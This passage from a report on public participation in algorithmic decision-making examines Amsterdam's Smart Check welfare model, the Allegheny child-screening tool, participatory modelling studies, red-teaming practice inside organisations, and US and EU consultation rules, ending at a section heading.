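All three percentages also depend on investigators' verdicts, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. If investigators had been too hard on one group, a model that copied them would have seemed accurate. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs an AI research laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, warned that the model could learn old biases from past cases. Matias and Price think public involvement can help with measurement faults like this one, but here an academic raised it.

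The city also tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few governments do before they launch an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had needed investigating, they gave non-Western nationals less weight and Western nationals more. Among people whose applications had been fine, they did the reverse. After retraining, the two groups had almost equal shares of wrong flags. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

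But the analysts had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports later found that the gap between full-time parents and other people had grown. The city had never checked whether its model treated parents differently. Neither the city's summary of the council's objections nor the journalists' account suggests that the council had asked for such a check.

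### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer. According to Lighthouse Reports, it was hardly any better at picking out applications that needed investigating. Its bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch people more likely than non-Dutch people.

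The excess of flags is easier to explain than the reversed bias. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a threshold that suited the training data was probably too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it.

Some of the gap between women and men may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women, and a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. The real numbers may have been different, but a pilot of this size can easily miss a moderate bias or suggest one that isn't there.

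This may be why the city and the journalists describe the results so differently. Openresearch.amsterdam says the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports says the model performed worse than in earlier tests and was biased. It also points out that Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the two could not be compared side by side. The city would have learned more if caseworkers had separately screened the same applications.

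In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city couldn't be sure the model did not discriminate. De Koning's team had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimates that the project cost around €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the recipients predict the failure?

The Participation Council warned of bias only in general terms. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told journalists that a discriminatory computer system was "precisely one of the reasons" the group had opposed the pilot. The published accounts mention age but don't otherwise say which groups the council expected the model to treat unfairly. Such a general warning would have seemed correct both in 2022, when the model was harder on men and foreigners, and in 2023, when it was harder on women and Dutch people. Lighthouse Reports compared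 people by gender, age, nationality and parenthood, and almost any model would show some gap in so many comparisons.

The council mainly rejected the model's purpose. Its complaint about proportion would apply even to a perfectly unbiased model. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 24 of them and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest will still flag about 49 innocent people, twice as many as the guilty people it catches. The city could reply that it was looking for honest mistakes as well as fraud, so 3% was too low a figure for judging the model. But the city could not use a bias test to decide how many innocent people it is reasonable to investigate for each mistake found.

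A count of failures leaves out objections of this kind, because counting failures means accepting the system's purpose. A developer who records only errors would note that the council disliked the age variable, remove it and mark the complaint as resolved. The city came close to doing this in its *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, which cite the council's "valuable input" on Smart Check as an example to follow but do not mention there that the council wanted the project to end.

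Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, agreed with the council, arguing that the city shouldn't use people's past behaviour to judge what they will do in future. He also made a more precise technical criticism than any reported from the council. Correcting the model for nationality, he wrote, might leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes, and such bias would be hard to detect. He didn't need experience of living on welfare to see this, but the council had asked the city to stop almost a year before he saw the plan.

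If the city had listened in March 2022, it would have saved some of the money and would not have tried the model on real applicants. But it might never have measured the bias of its own caseworkers, who did all the screening after the pilot ended. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision to accept bias. Van der Vliet said that recipients had always called the old process discriminatory. The test at least partly supported them, since it found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men.

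The council and de Zwart also had other ideas for the city. Van der Vliet wanted it to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied, which could use much of the same data with far less risk to the people it flagged.

Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because of possible discrimination, leaving the objection to its purpose unanswered. In principle, a model that passed the bias test could have gone ahead. The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The official notice says an evaluation had found that the council system wasn't working properly, and does not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

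### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a similar score in child protection since August 2016. When somebody phones to report that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The tool uses county records to give each child a score from 1 to 20. A high score for any child in the household normally leads to an investigation, unless a supervisor overrules it.

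Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says that "community engagement" and an ethical review preceded the launch. It does not report what residents said or whether the county changed anything in response. The two ethics reviewers concluded that the tool was appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. They were independent of the development team, although one worked at the same university as one of the developers. Residents' early views can't be compared with later findings without a record of their advice like the one in Amsterdam.

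More is known about what people thought once the tool was in use. *The Devil is in the Details*, by researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and HRDAG, summarises earlier studies and reporting. Many families may not have known that the tool existed. Those who did were worried about how the county used and supervised it, but had no clear way to get their concerns addressed. Community members and others feared racial bias. Some of their suggestions did not involve software, such as better hiring and training of staff and changes to state law.

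Some call screeners suspected that the tool gave higher scores to families who had been involved with public agencies before. They sometimes ignored a high score if they thought poverty was the main reason for it. Because screeners didn't always follow the tool's advice, the county's investigation rates for Black and white children differed less than they otherwise would have. Screeners use the tool and aren't scored by it, but they see many cases, whereas a family sees only its own. They still had to guess at the reasons for a score, because the tool didn't show them the exact information behind it.

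### What the reanalysis found

The ACLU asked the county for data and documents, and by July 2021 it had the weights of the model then in use. It also received child-protection records from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables for each family. The researchers could therefore retrain the model without particular kinds of information and see how the scores changed.

They first looked at how the tool combines siblings' scores. The county's rule puts a whole family in the high-risk group if one child scores at least 18 and one is under 16. If three siblings, one of them under 16, score 5, 10 and 18, the family is therefore high-risk even when the call is about the child who scored 5. Scores of 18 to 20 cover the top 15% of children. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of having at least one child in that range, and a family with five would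 have a 56% chance. In practice, siblings share many records, so the increase is smaller, but using the highest score still makes large families look riskier.

Under this rule the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Family size did not explain the difference, since Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

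The researchers then removed records that families can't change, such as whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. The jail record alone affected 65% of Black households and 40% of others. The researchers measured accuracy with the developers' own statistic, the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later removed from home than to one who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.739 with these permanent records and 0.737 without them.

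This result is the most useful one for the county because it suggests that the county could drop the permanent records while losing almost no accuracy. The same was true of mental health and addiction records. In some pairs of cases where the model's other inputs were identical, the score was up to three points higher if records showed that the person accused of neglect had used these services. HRDAG (2023) says that the US Department of Justice was also concerned that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities.

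However, removing the permanent records would have reduced the racial disparity only slightly. Among referrals involving at least five people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4% of those with a Black household member and 30% of the others. Without the permanent records, this gap fell from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6. Most of the gap must have come from other information in the model, from the way the county combined scores, or from real differences in how often the agency removed children.

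The statistic has a weakness that matters more to families. The county says the score estimates how likely a child is to come to harm, but the model predicts whether the agency will remove the child from home within two years. If the agency removes a child unnecessarily, predicting that removal still counts as a success. A high score can also set off an investigation, so the tool may help cause the removals that seem to confirm its predictions. A parent might well ask why a removal counts as proof of danger, and retraining the model would not answer that question.

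The reanalysis also has limits. The researchers studied one version of the tool, which the county had replaced by the time they published, though they believed several of its design choices remained. The ACLU is a campaigning organisation, and its researchers openly criticise the child-protection system as a whole. Higher scores for Black households also don't show whether the tool made the county's decisions more or less equal than those call screeners made without it.

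The researchers asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received no reply when they published. The county's page still describes the tool as in use. It points to the ethical review and to outside evaluations from 2018 and 2019, but does not mention the reanalysis.

### Findings that needed the government's data

Most of the confirmed faults in the two systems came to light through data that no resident could have collected:

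| Finding | Who made it | When | What they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check used age as a risk factor | Participation Council | Before use | The city's list of variables |
| It wrongly flagged more non-Western applicants | City analysts | Before use | Past applications and new checks by investigators |
| Its bias reversed | City analysts and journalists | During the pilot | Results for real applicants |
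| It wrongly flagged more parents | Journalists | After the pilot | Tests that only the city could run |
| The Allegheny tool seemed to penalise past contact with agencies | Call screeners | In use | Experience of many cases |
| Permanent records added little accuracy | ACLU and HRDAG | In use | Model weights and family records |

The Participation Council needed only a clear explanation and a list of variables, and it could use them before anyone came to harm. Measuring how often a model wrongly flags each group takes thousands of outcomes, along with personal details that privacy law protects. Residents can still contribute to such a measurement. Here, they could have suggested comparing parents with other people and left the calculation to the city.

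Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains how journalists tested Amsterdam's system while protecting people's privacy. They wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real cases, and the city returned only totals for each group. A residents' council with a statistician could do the same before a launch, but it would have to trust the city to report the totals honestly. Even an honest city could make mistakes. When Amsterdam repeated parts of its own analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results.

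Most governments are less helpful to outside investigators. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud-detection model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe outside tests in which struggling mothers who were not Dutch were among those with the highest scores. The tests also found that being young or speaking little Dutch raised the score further. By then the model had been scoring real people for years. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, reports that the journalists got key information only because officials sent it by accident. In Denmark, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, a company that develops welfare-fraud algorithms refused to give researchers details of its contracts because they were confidential.

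Residents can still influence policy without such data. In Austin, Texas, about 409 people took part in five meetings on AI in 2025 and 2026, and their views went into published briefs that informed recommendations to the city. Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"*, present this as evidence that communities can help govern AI. They also argue that people closest to a harm are often the first to recognise it. That may be true, but their essay doesn't list faults that residents found in a particular system or compare residents with experts. One of its contributors founded the organisation that ran the meetings.

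Public registers of algorithms could give residents some of the information they need. The Dutch national register aims to help citizens "better control" the government, according to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026). Its entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, explains what data the model used and which staff checked its advice, and lists the model as out of use. The entry was last edited in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended. It still says that the model treats most groups more equally than caseworkers do and is better at choosing whom to investigate, but it does not give the pilot's results.

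## Interviews, surveys and reviews on trust and co-optation

The Dutch register's entry for Smart Check makes the program look better than its pilot did, so a resident who reads it might trust the program more than they should. Consultation can also lead people to trust a system too much, and critics suspect that some organisations want that result.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is something people feel, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. Magana Arango and Shilton, in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, apply this distinction to 95 projects that involved people from outside the research team in AI. They define trust as the attitude that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be hurt. It depends on the person's character and culture, the situation, and past experience. A pleasant workshop can therefore raise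 trust without improving the system. People can also distrust an organisation more than its model, as they did with the Environment Agency in Pickering.

A survey after a workshop can't tell trust from trustworthiness. An experiment could, if researchers chose at random who took part and then asked everyone about one of two chatbots, one sound and one with known faults. The figures in this example are invented:

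| Share who trust the chatbot | Sound chatbot | Faulty chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People not involved | 50% | 50% |
| People involved, first possible result | 70% | 70% |
| People involved, second possible result | 70% | 20% |

In the first result, taking part made people more trusting whether or not the chatbot deserved it. In the second, it helped them tell the two chatbots apart. A company that surveyed only users of the sound chatbot would see trust rise from 50% to 70% under either result. Researchers could also add a group whose suggestions the developer collected and ignored. If that group's trust rose just as much, a company could gain trust by asking for suggestions without using them.

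Magana Arango and Shilton call the link between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven". Only 57 of the 95 projects they collected described their methods in much detail, so it is often hard to tell what participants could have changed. They looked for variety and stopped searching when they found no new types of project, so their collection can't show how common each practice is.

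### Managers who helped to build models

Much of the evidence on how participation affects people comes from group model building, in which members of an organisation work with a specialist to model one of their own problems. *Group Model Building*, by Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, collected 81 cases. About half were in companies, and most participants, apart from students, were managers. Unlike a welfare applicant, a manager can often choose whether to act on a model.

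The results look very good:

| Outcome | Cases that assessed it | Cases with a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' reaction | 21 | 21 |
| Insight into the problem | 71 | 67 |
| Commitment to the conclusions | 30 | 27 |
| Quality of communication | 32 | 31 |

Of the 154 results, 146 (95%) were good. But 67 of the 81 cases were descriptive case studies, and 12 more relied on a questionnaire filled in afterwards. One study tested people before and after. Only one had a comparison group, and it did not assign people at random. Rouwette and colleagues suspected that failures were less likely to be published. They also repeated an earlier warning that client and consultant may both play down a failure to save face.

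Only the before-and-after study and the one with a comparison group measured insight and agreement objectively. Both found that participants understood the problem better afterwards. In the before-and-after study, however, participants' views of the problem did not become significantly more alike. In the study with a comparison group, they agreed more about goals but not significantly more about how to reach them.

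A comparison group can change a study's conclusion. Rouwette and colleagues describe a 1990 study in which people knew more about a problem after using a computer simulation, but a control group taught in a traditional way did about as well. Without the control group, the simulation would have seemed to cause the improvement.

Rouwette and colleagues did not record how many mistakes participants found in a model. This was reasonable, since the projects aimed to help managers learn and agree, but it means that the 95% is almost no evidence of whether the models were any good.

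The review *Group model building effectiveness* (2002) covers 107 cases, but researchers had assessed them in such different ways that many were hard to compare. Later studies were more rigorous. In *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016) counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987, some of them controlled experiments. They found some evidence that group model building improves communication and agreement more than ordinary facilitation does, but nobody had compared it with other structured ways of working on a problem. They asked for more studies outside the laboratory and for objective measures alongside questionnaires.

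Comparison groups are possible. *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* describes an experiment with 13 groups that used the method and 13 that did not, although it measured people's perceptions, which can improve even if their decisions don't.

In *Assessing the efficacy of group model building workshops in an applied setting*, Valcourt, Walters and colleagues (2020) interviewed members of community groups before the workshops, turned the interviews into diagrams of cause and effect, and compared these with the model each group built. People's views were more closely aligned after they had met as a group. This comparison is more objective evidence than asking people whether they agree, but a group can agree on a mistake. The researchers who combined German anglers' diagrams thought that people who fish together had picked up the same wrong beliefs.

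### Asking the people who stayed

An evaluation can also miss people who stopped taking part. In the valley of the River Tamar in south-west England, farmers, officials, residents and others helped develop a model of how sediment and faecal bacteria reach the water. Krueger, Inman and Chilvers report in *Learning outcomes from participatory modelling* that 19 people took part at various stages. Inman, who had run the meetings, later interviewed the eight who had attended most of them.

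Even if all eight trusted the model, the share of the 19 who trusted it could have been as low as 42%. The other 11 may have been busy, bored or unconvinced, and the interviews can't show which. The eight may also have found it awkward to criticise the project to its organiser.

Krueger and colleagues had expected people to trust the model more if they examined it closely, but often the chance to examine it seemed to be enough on its own. Participants discussed the data and the sources of pollution, but needed prompting to question the model's assumptions. At one point the researchers sensed "blind faith" in the modeller, who was Krueger himself. Two participants were more careful. One wanted peer review before accepting the model, and the other wanted it compared with other models.

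The interview question about whether trust had grown within the group also defined trust oddly, as accepting what someone says "without evidence or investigation". By that definition, anyone who checked a colleague's figures was showing a lack of trust, although checking is what participants should do in validation.

Besides making people feel good, the meetings had practical results. Participants supplied local data, and one institution changed its practices after group members questioned its figures. Both results could make a model more trustworthy, regardless of what interviewees said about trust.

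### Who decides whether a project worked

Hebden Bridge, a Yorkshire town of about 4,500 people, flooded twice in the summer of 2012. The Environment Agency, the local council and the University of Nottingham then asked local people to help choose ways to reduce flood damage. In *Participatory modelling for stakeholder involvement in the development of flood risk management*, Maskrey, Mount and colleagues (2016) evaluated both the project's process and its results, which few earlier flood projects had done.

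The group had 40 members. Fourteen worked for the Agency or the council, and four came from the university that ran the project. Only five were residents who did not represent an organisation. Participants mostly thought that the discussions were open and that everyone had equal standing. They also said the group had too few ordinary residents to represent the town.

Together they built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends on the items that lead to it. The researchers scored each flood measure by comparing its probability when damage was low with its probability when damage was high. For example, if the chance that households had flood plans was 60% when damage was low and 30% when it was high, the gap would be 30 percentage points. A large gap meant that flood plans and damage were closely linked in the network.

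The network represented participants' beliefs, so a useless measure would score well if they all thought it worked. Maskrey and colleagues described the scores as showing participants' confidence in each measure, and said engineers would still need their usual models to appraise the options.

The researchers evaluated practical outcomes by interviewing four people, all staff at the Agency or the council, and took the criteria for success from the same interviews. These criteria included whether residents accepted personal responsibility for flooding and whether the public had realistic expectations of the agencies. Both are sensible aims in a town where flood walls are difficult and expensive to build, but they would also make the agencies' work easier. Residents might have chosen another test, such as whether fewer homes flooded.

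Residents rarely mentioned the exchange of knowledge as a strength of the project, while officials often did. Maskrey and colleagues suggest that officials overestimated how easy the process was for people without technical training, but it is hard to be sure because there were so few residents to ask.

### Arnstein's ladder

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who studied public planning in the United States, proposed judging participation by how much power it gives people. Her ladder has eight rungs. The examples here apply it to the imaginary chatbot that advises tenants:

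| Rung | Example |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | A tenants' union runs the chatbot |
| 7. Delegated power | Tenants have the final say on advice about eviction |
| 6. Partnership | Tenants and the developer decide together when to release it |
| 5. Placation | Two tenants join a panel that the developer can overrule |
| 4. Consultation | The developer asks tenants for comments and promises nothing |
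| 3. Informing | The developer tells tenants what it has built |
| 2. Therapy | The developer runs sessions to cure tenants of their worries |
| 1. Manipulation | Tenants sit on a committee that exists for publicity |

Arnstein called the lowest two rungs of her ladder of citizen participation non-participation and the next three tokenism. She wrote that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Sharvari Bondre quotes this sentence in an essay for the Technical University of Munich's AI ethics institute and applies the argument to AI.

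Much AI testing seems stuck near the middle of the ladder. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports that a 2023 review by Delgado and colleagues, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, found that evaluations tend to consult users or campaign groups without giving them power over decisions or the interpretation of results.

The ladder is useful for judging who decides, but it is a poor guide to how many faults people will find. A tenant on rung 4 might spot the dangerous advice about hostels that a tenants' union on rung 8 misses. The ladder also presents a community as if it were one person. Sterling, Zellner and colleagues (2019) warn in *Try, try again* that individuals can't represent a whole group of stakeholders. Giving two tenants a veto gives them power over other tenants as well as the developer.

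Sterling and colleagues, 13 specialists who drew on their own successes and failures in participatory modelling, also describe a dilemma about whom to invite. If a powerful landowner and a poor tenant both take part, the tenant may contribute less and end up even weaker. If the organisers leave the landowner out, people will question their right to choose the participants, and the results may be less useful. The specialists offer no general solution.

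### Hunters and scientists on one committee

The Alaska Beluga Whale Committee is higher up the ladder of participation. Hunters and biologists founded it partly to avoid another sudden hunting ban. *Integration or co-optation?* (Fernandez-Gimenez, Huntington and Frost, 2006) examines how the committee's research used hunters' knowledge. Hunters proposed hypotheses, collected samples and helped to interpret the data, whereas in many projects local people only collect samples.

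Hunters often saw science as a tool of state control, yet they worked with the scientists successfully. Fernandez-Gimenez and colleagues credit this success to the committee's membership rules, which gave hunters a real share of power, and to open decisions and years of formal and informal contact. People can apparently help check an institution's work without trusting it first, though they may need some power over it.

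They doubted that short projects, such as environmental impact assessments, could achieve the same. A company's test in the last weeks before a release would be shorter than many of those assessments. But the study covers only one committee, and Huntington had been involved in Alaskan whale research himself. The study also looked for signs that the two kinds of knowledge were coming together, rather than counting the errors that hunters corrected.

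### Participation-washing

Sloane and colleagues argued in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022) that organisations use participation to make AI look more legitimate than it is, a practice critics call participation-washing. In Bondre's summary, critics accuse companies of either asking for comments after deciding what to build or describing poorly paid work, such as labelling data or moderating content, as community engagement.

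Magana Arango and Shilton add a third version, in which a company consults users to improve its product but leaves out other people the product affects. For example, a letting agent's suggestions may make a tenant-scoring program quicker to use without making it fairer to tenants.

The charge of participation-washing is easy to overstate. A company that pays people properly to label harmful answers may learn a great deal from them, and it can fairly call this work testing. The charge applies when the company presents the same work as evidence that a community approved of the system.

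Some participants would prefer no system at all. Bondre describes a Danish project on helping unemployed people into work. The data scientists assumed they should build an algorithm to profile each person, but caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in how the organisation worked. Funders and employers usually expect a technical product, so it can be hard to conclude, even in a well-run consultation, that nobody should build one.

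Sterling and colleagues give an example in which modellers did change their approach. In Thailand, they first tried to settle a dispute about extending a national park with a model that drew boundaries on a map. The model made it difficult to discuss anything except where the boundary should go, and the effort failed. Other methods, including role-playing games, then moved the discussion to who could use which resources.

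### Whose findings count in AI testing

Professional testers also struggle to get unwelcome findings accepted. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on accounts of their organisations from 17 people in China who worked on red-teaming or in closely related jobs. Eleven said red-teaming began after developers had built the software, and four mentioned testing just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes and a possible delay.

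One tester's team got into a weather-prediction system through a back door and paused the sensors connected to the AI model. The team's leaders had at first liked some invented disaster reports from the tests, which they thought might attract attention on social media, but they told the team to stop once they understood how serious the flaw was. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said, meaning the people who defend the system. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that a win for the defenders would save trouble later.

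Red teams were often small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another team consisted of four part-time interns. If employees with technical skills and access to the system can be overruled, a group of residents with neither will probably be easier to overrule.

Testers did not always decide what to look for. One expert received a government list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make a chatbot use them. An engineer at an online shop said the company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry on AI safety, because regulators would target the worst. A resident who reported bad advice to such a company might find that nobody was checking for that fault.

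Ren and colleagues found their 17 interviewees through professional networks and personal referrals, and more than half had worked in red-teaming for less than a year. These accounts can't show how common such pressure is, and the managers might have described events differently. But several interviewees independently described late testing and pressure from above, so one unhappy employee is unlikely to explain the pattern.

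*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* shows that outsiders can lose influence much earlier, when researchers decide what counts as harm. Its 22 interviewees had created or reused sets of prompts for testing language models. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. None had worked on red-teaming with an expert from another field, although some had worked with such experts on other projects.

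People who reused an older set of prompts usually inherited its definition of harm. One interviewee chose mostly prompts about illegal activity, which seemed more important than fake news about celebrities. Another, who was building a test about stigma, collected examples from people and earlier papers, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Somebody has to make such choices, but people elsewhere who later use the test may not know about them.

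Interviewees rarely challenged a definition of harm once it was built into a set of prompts, though one removed 100 copyright prompts from an existing test because their labels did not match his understanding of the law. An affected person who disagreed with a label would have no obvious way to do the same.

The interviewees weren't hostile to outside help. One thought that scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to some ideas than computer scientists. Another said that human evaluators were very hard to recruit. A third had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Only three of the 22 interviewees worked in industry, so the study is better evidence about the people who build public tests than about the companies that use them.

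### What people can find without power

Someone who mainly wants to catch failures could argue that concerns about trust and co-optation matter little, because people can find errors even if nobody has promised to listen to them. In Amsterdam, for example, benefit recipients got the city to remove age from Smart Check, even though it rejected their main demand.

Sterling and colleagues describe a similar correction to a flood model. The modellers had defined flooding as a particular depth of water. At a workshop, residents pointed out that flooding meant different things depending on whom and what it affected. The modellers then let each user set the depth. The residents did not need a veto to get this change, because the modellers had no reason to refuse it.

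One engineer interviewed by Ren and colleagues described a therapy chatbot that psychologists had advised on. The chatbot used standard questionnaires, which were sound in themselves, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them, so the company shortened the questionnaires. The psychologists' knowledge of how patients respond to a therapist did not reliably tell them how users would respond to a chatbot.

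All these corrections took little work. People without power may be able to fix a threshold or shorten a questionnaire, while a developer ignores an objection that would take six months of work to address. If researchers then count only the accepted corrections, it will look as if the participants noticed nothing serious.

Developers also have a practical reason to answer their testers, because people who feel ignored may leave, and those who remain would find fewer faults. In the tenancy example, ten tenants, each with a 20% chance of finding any given failure, would find about 18 of the 20 failures that depend on a tenant's circumstances. If only four stayed, roughly the share who attended most of the Tamar meetings, they would find about 12. People leave projects for many reasons, though, and those in the Tamar valley may not have felt ignored.

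### Four signs of co-optation

Motives are hard to prove. Outsiders can more easily check how an organisation ran a consultation:

| Sign | What to ask | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late timing | Could the developer still change the design when people first met? | Some faults appear only in the finished system |
| No access to evidence | Did people see test results and assumptions, or only a presentation? | The data include private records |
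| No published answer | Can anyone read each objection and what the developer did about it? | Participants asked for confidentiality |
| No power to delay | Could a serious objection postpone the release? | The law leaves the decision to elected officials |

One sign alone is weak evidence. For example, a final check just before release is useful because late changes to a system can introduce new faults, but it is a bad sign if no one consults the affected community earlier.

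Access to evidence may not be enough either. The Tamar participants could question every assumption in the model, but mostly did not until prompted. Their own adviser, such as a statistician who doesn't work for the developer, might have helped. But the participants had mixed feelings about involving other scientists, who might have made the meetings too technical and discouraged people from speaking.

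A published answer would list each objection, what the developer changed, and the reason if it changed nothing. This would make it harder to hide an awkward finding. It would also record false alarms, which case histories tend to leave out. Researchers would then have some of the data they need to compare affected people with experts.

The power to delay matters most when a finding is expensive to act on, as it was for the weather software. Participants could have this power without having a veto. A rule could let them postpone a release for two weeks while the developer investigates a serious objection, which would limit the delay if they turned out to be wrong.

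## Review rules, costs and the power to stop a release

A developer can promise to consult affected people, answer their objections and postpone a release if they find something serious, but it can break that promise when the launch date gets close. A legal duty would make the promise harder to break. For about four months, the US government imposed the consultation part of such a duty on its own agencies.

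### From a duty to consult to an option to comment

The duty to consult came from *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes management rules for federal agencies. The duty applied to AI whose output was a main basis for decisions about people's rights or their access to housing, credit, benefits and similar things. From 1 December 2024, agencies had to "consult affected communities" while designing, developing and using such a system, and take account of what they heard. They also had to ask for the wider public's views where appropriate.

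Agencies could choose how to consult, and the suggested methods ranged from public hearings to a "Tell Us About Your Experience" sheet. One suggestion, a post-transaction survey, reaches people only once a system is already handling their cases. Agencies had to ask what people thought of the planned safeguards and publish a plain-language description of the system, but the consultation rule did not require them to share test results. For fraud detection, they could consult a representative group instead of the people under investigation. This was a sensible compromise, since benefit recipients can criticise a list of risk factors without knowing whom the agency suspects.

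An agency was not supposed to use a system if feedback led it to conclude that the system would do more harm than good. The agency made that judgement itself, and its chief AI officer could waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work.

In April 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, or M-25-21, replaced the earlier memo. Agencies must now give users and the public "an option" to submit feedback, where appropriate. The requirement no longer mentions affected communities, although a list of recommended methods still refers to "affected groups". The new memo also drops the minimum requirements that agencies tell people when AI led to a decision against them and, usually, let them choose a human instead. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, describes the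 new memo as similar in some ways but more flexible and more dependent on each agency.

The new memo still requires testing and an impact assessment before use, and it presumes that AI used for benefits decisions or fraud detection is high-impact. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. The memo requires that person to receive the reviewer's comments but does not require them to receive the public's. OMB could strengthen the rule at little cost by putting both sets of comments in the file that person receives.

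Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using high-impact systems that do not. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them, though agencies should still apply the safeguards where practical and let people opt in or out when possible. This exemption could matter greatly to benefit recipients, because Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check had real consequences for the people it wrongly flagged.

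### Two European impact assessments

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must name the groups it is likely to affect and the specific risks to each, but they can do this without consulting those groups. A recital, which explains a law but creates no duty, adds that they "could involve" representatives of affected groups, in the version reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An essay on the OECD's AI policy website, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, says the Act requires stakeholder involvement, which overstates the law if it is referring to these assessments. The organisation sends its results to a regulator, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval.

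The duty has not started yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but that year the European Union passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and credit scoring. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless they change the design significantly before then. A city that launched a welfare program in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years without an assessment. *AI Omnibus*, by ECNL, a European non-profit that works on civil-society law, warns that companies will probably rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline, and objects that lawmakers made the change without proper public consultation.

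The amendment lets organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessments and requires the EU's AI Office to write a standard questionnaire. This should reduce duplicated work. The questionnaire could also include questions about whom the organisation consulted and what they found, which would at least show when an assessment was done without consulting anyone. Affected people may get some evidence indirectly, because national bodies that enforce equality law can ask regulators for a system's documents.

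The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, gives much fuller advice on participation in a method called HUDERIA. Organisations first analyse the risks where they will use the system. They may then consult the people it could affect, before assessing its impacts in detail and planning how to reduce them. HUDERIA recommends including people who face unusually high risk, are especially vulnerable or have little influence over the design. It also recommends that assessors consider how their own background limits what they notice. For instance, a team with no experience of living on benefits would record that gap and look for people who could fill it.

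However, consultation is optional, and HUDERIA as a whole is guidance with no legal effect, as the Council of Europe (2024) stated when it adopted the method. The order of the steps is another weakness. In the first step, organisations initially decide whether to build or use the system, with the help of "zero questions" such as whether existing methods would work better. If they consult people only afterwards, a group like Amsterdam's Participation Council would again be too late to influence the decision it cared about most.

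| Rule | Who must have a say | When | Evidence they must see | Can they delay release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (withdrawn) | Affected communities | Design, development and use | Plain-language description | No, the agency decides |
| M-25-21 | Users and the public, where appropriate | Design, development and use | None specified | No, the agency decides |
| Article 27 (from December 2027) | Nobody | Assessment before first use | None specified | No |
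| HUDERIA (voluntary) | Nobody, but it recommends those most at risk | After the first risk analysis | None, but it recommends clear, regular information | No |

None of these rules requires a written answer to each finding. The two US memos cover only federal agencies, and Article 27 covers organisations that use high-risk systems, so a company that releases a general chatbot does not have to consult anyone under these rules.

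### Stopping a project without a veto

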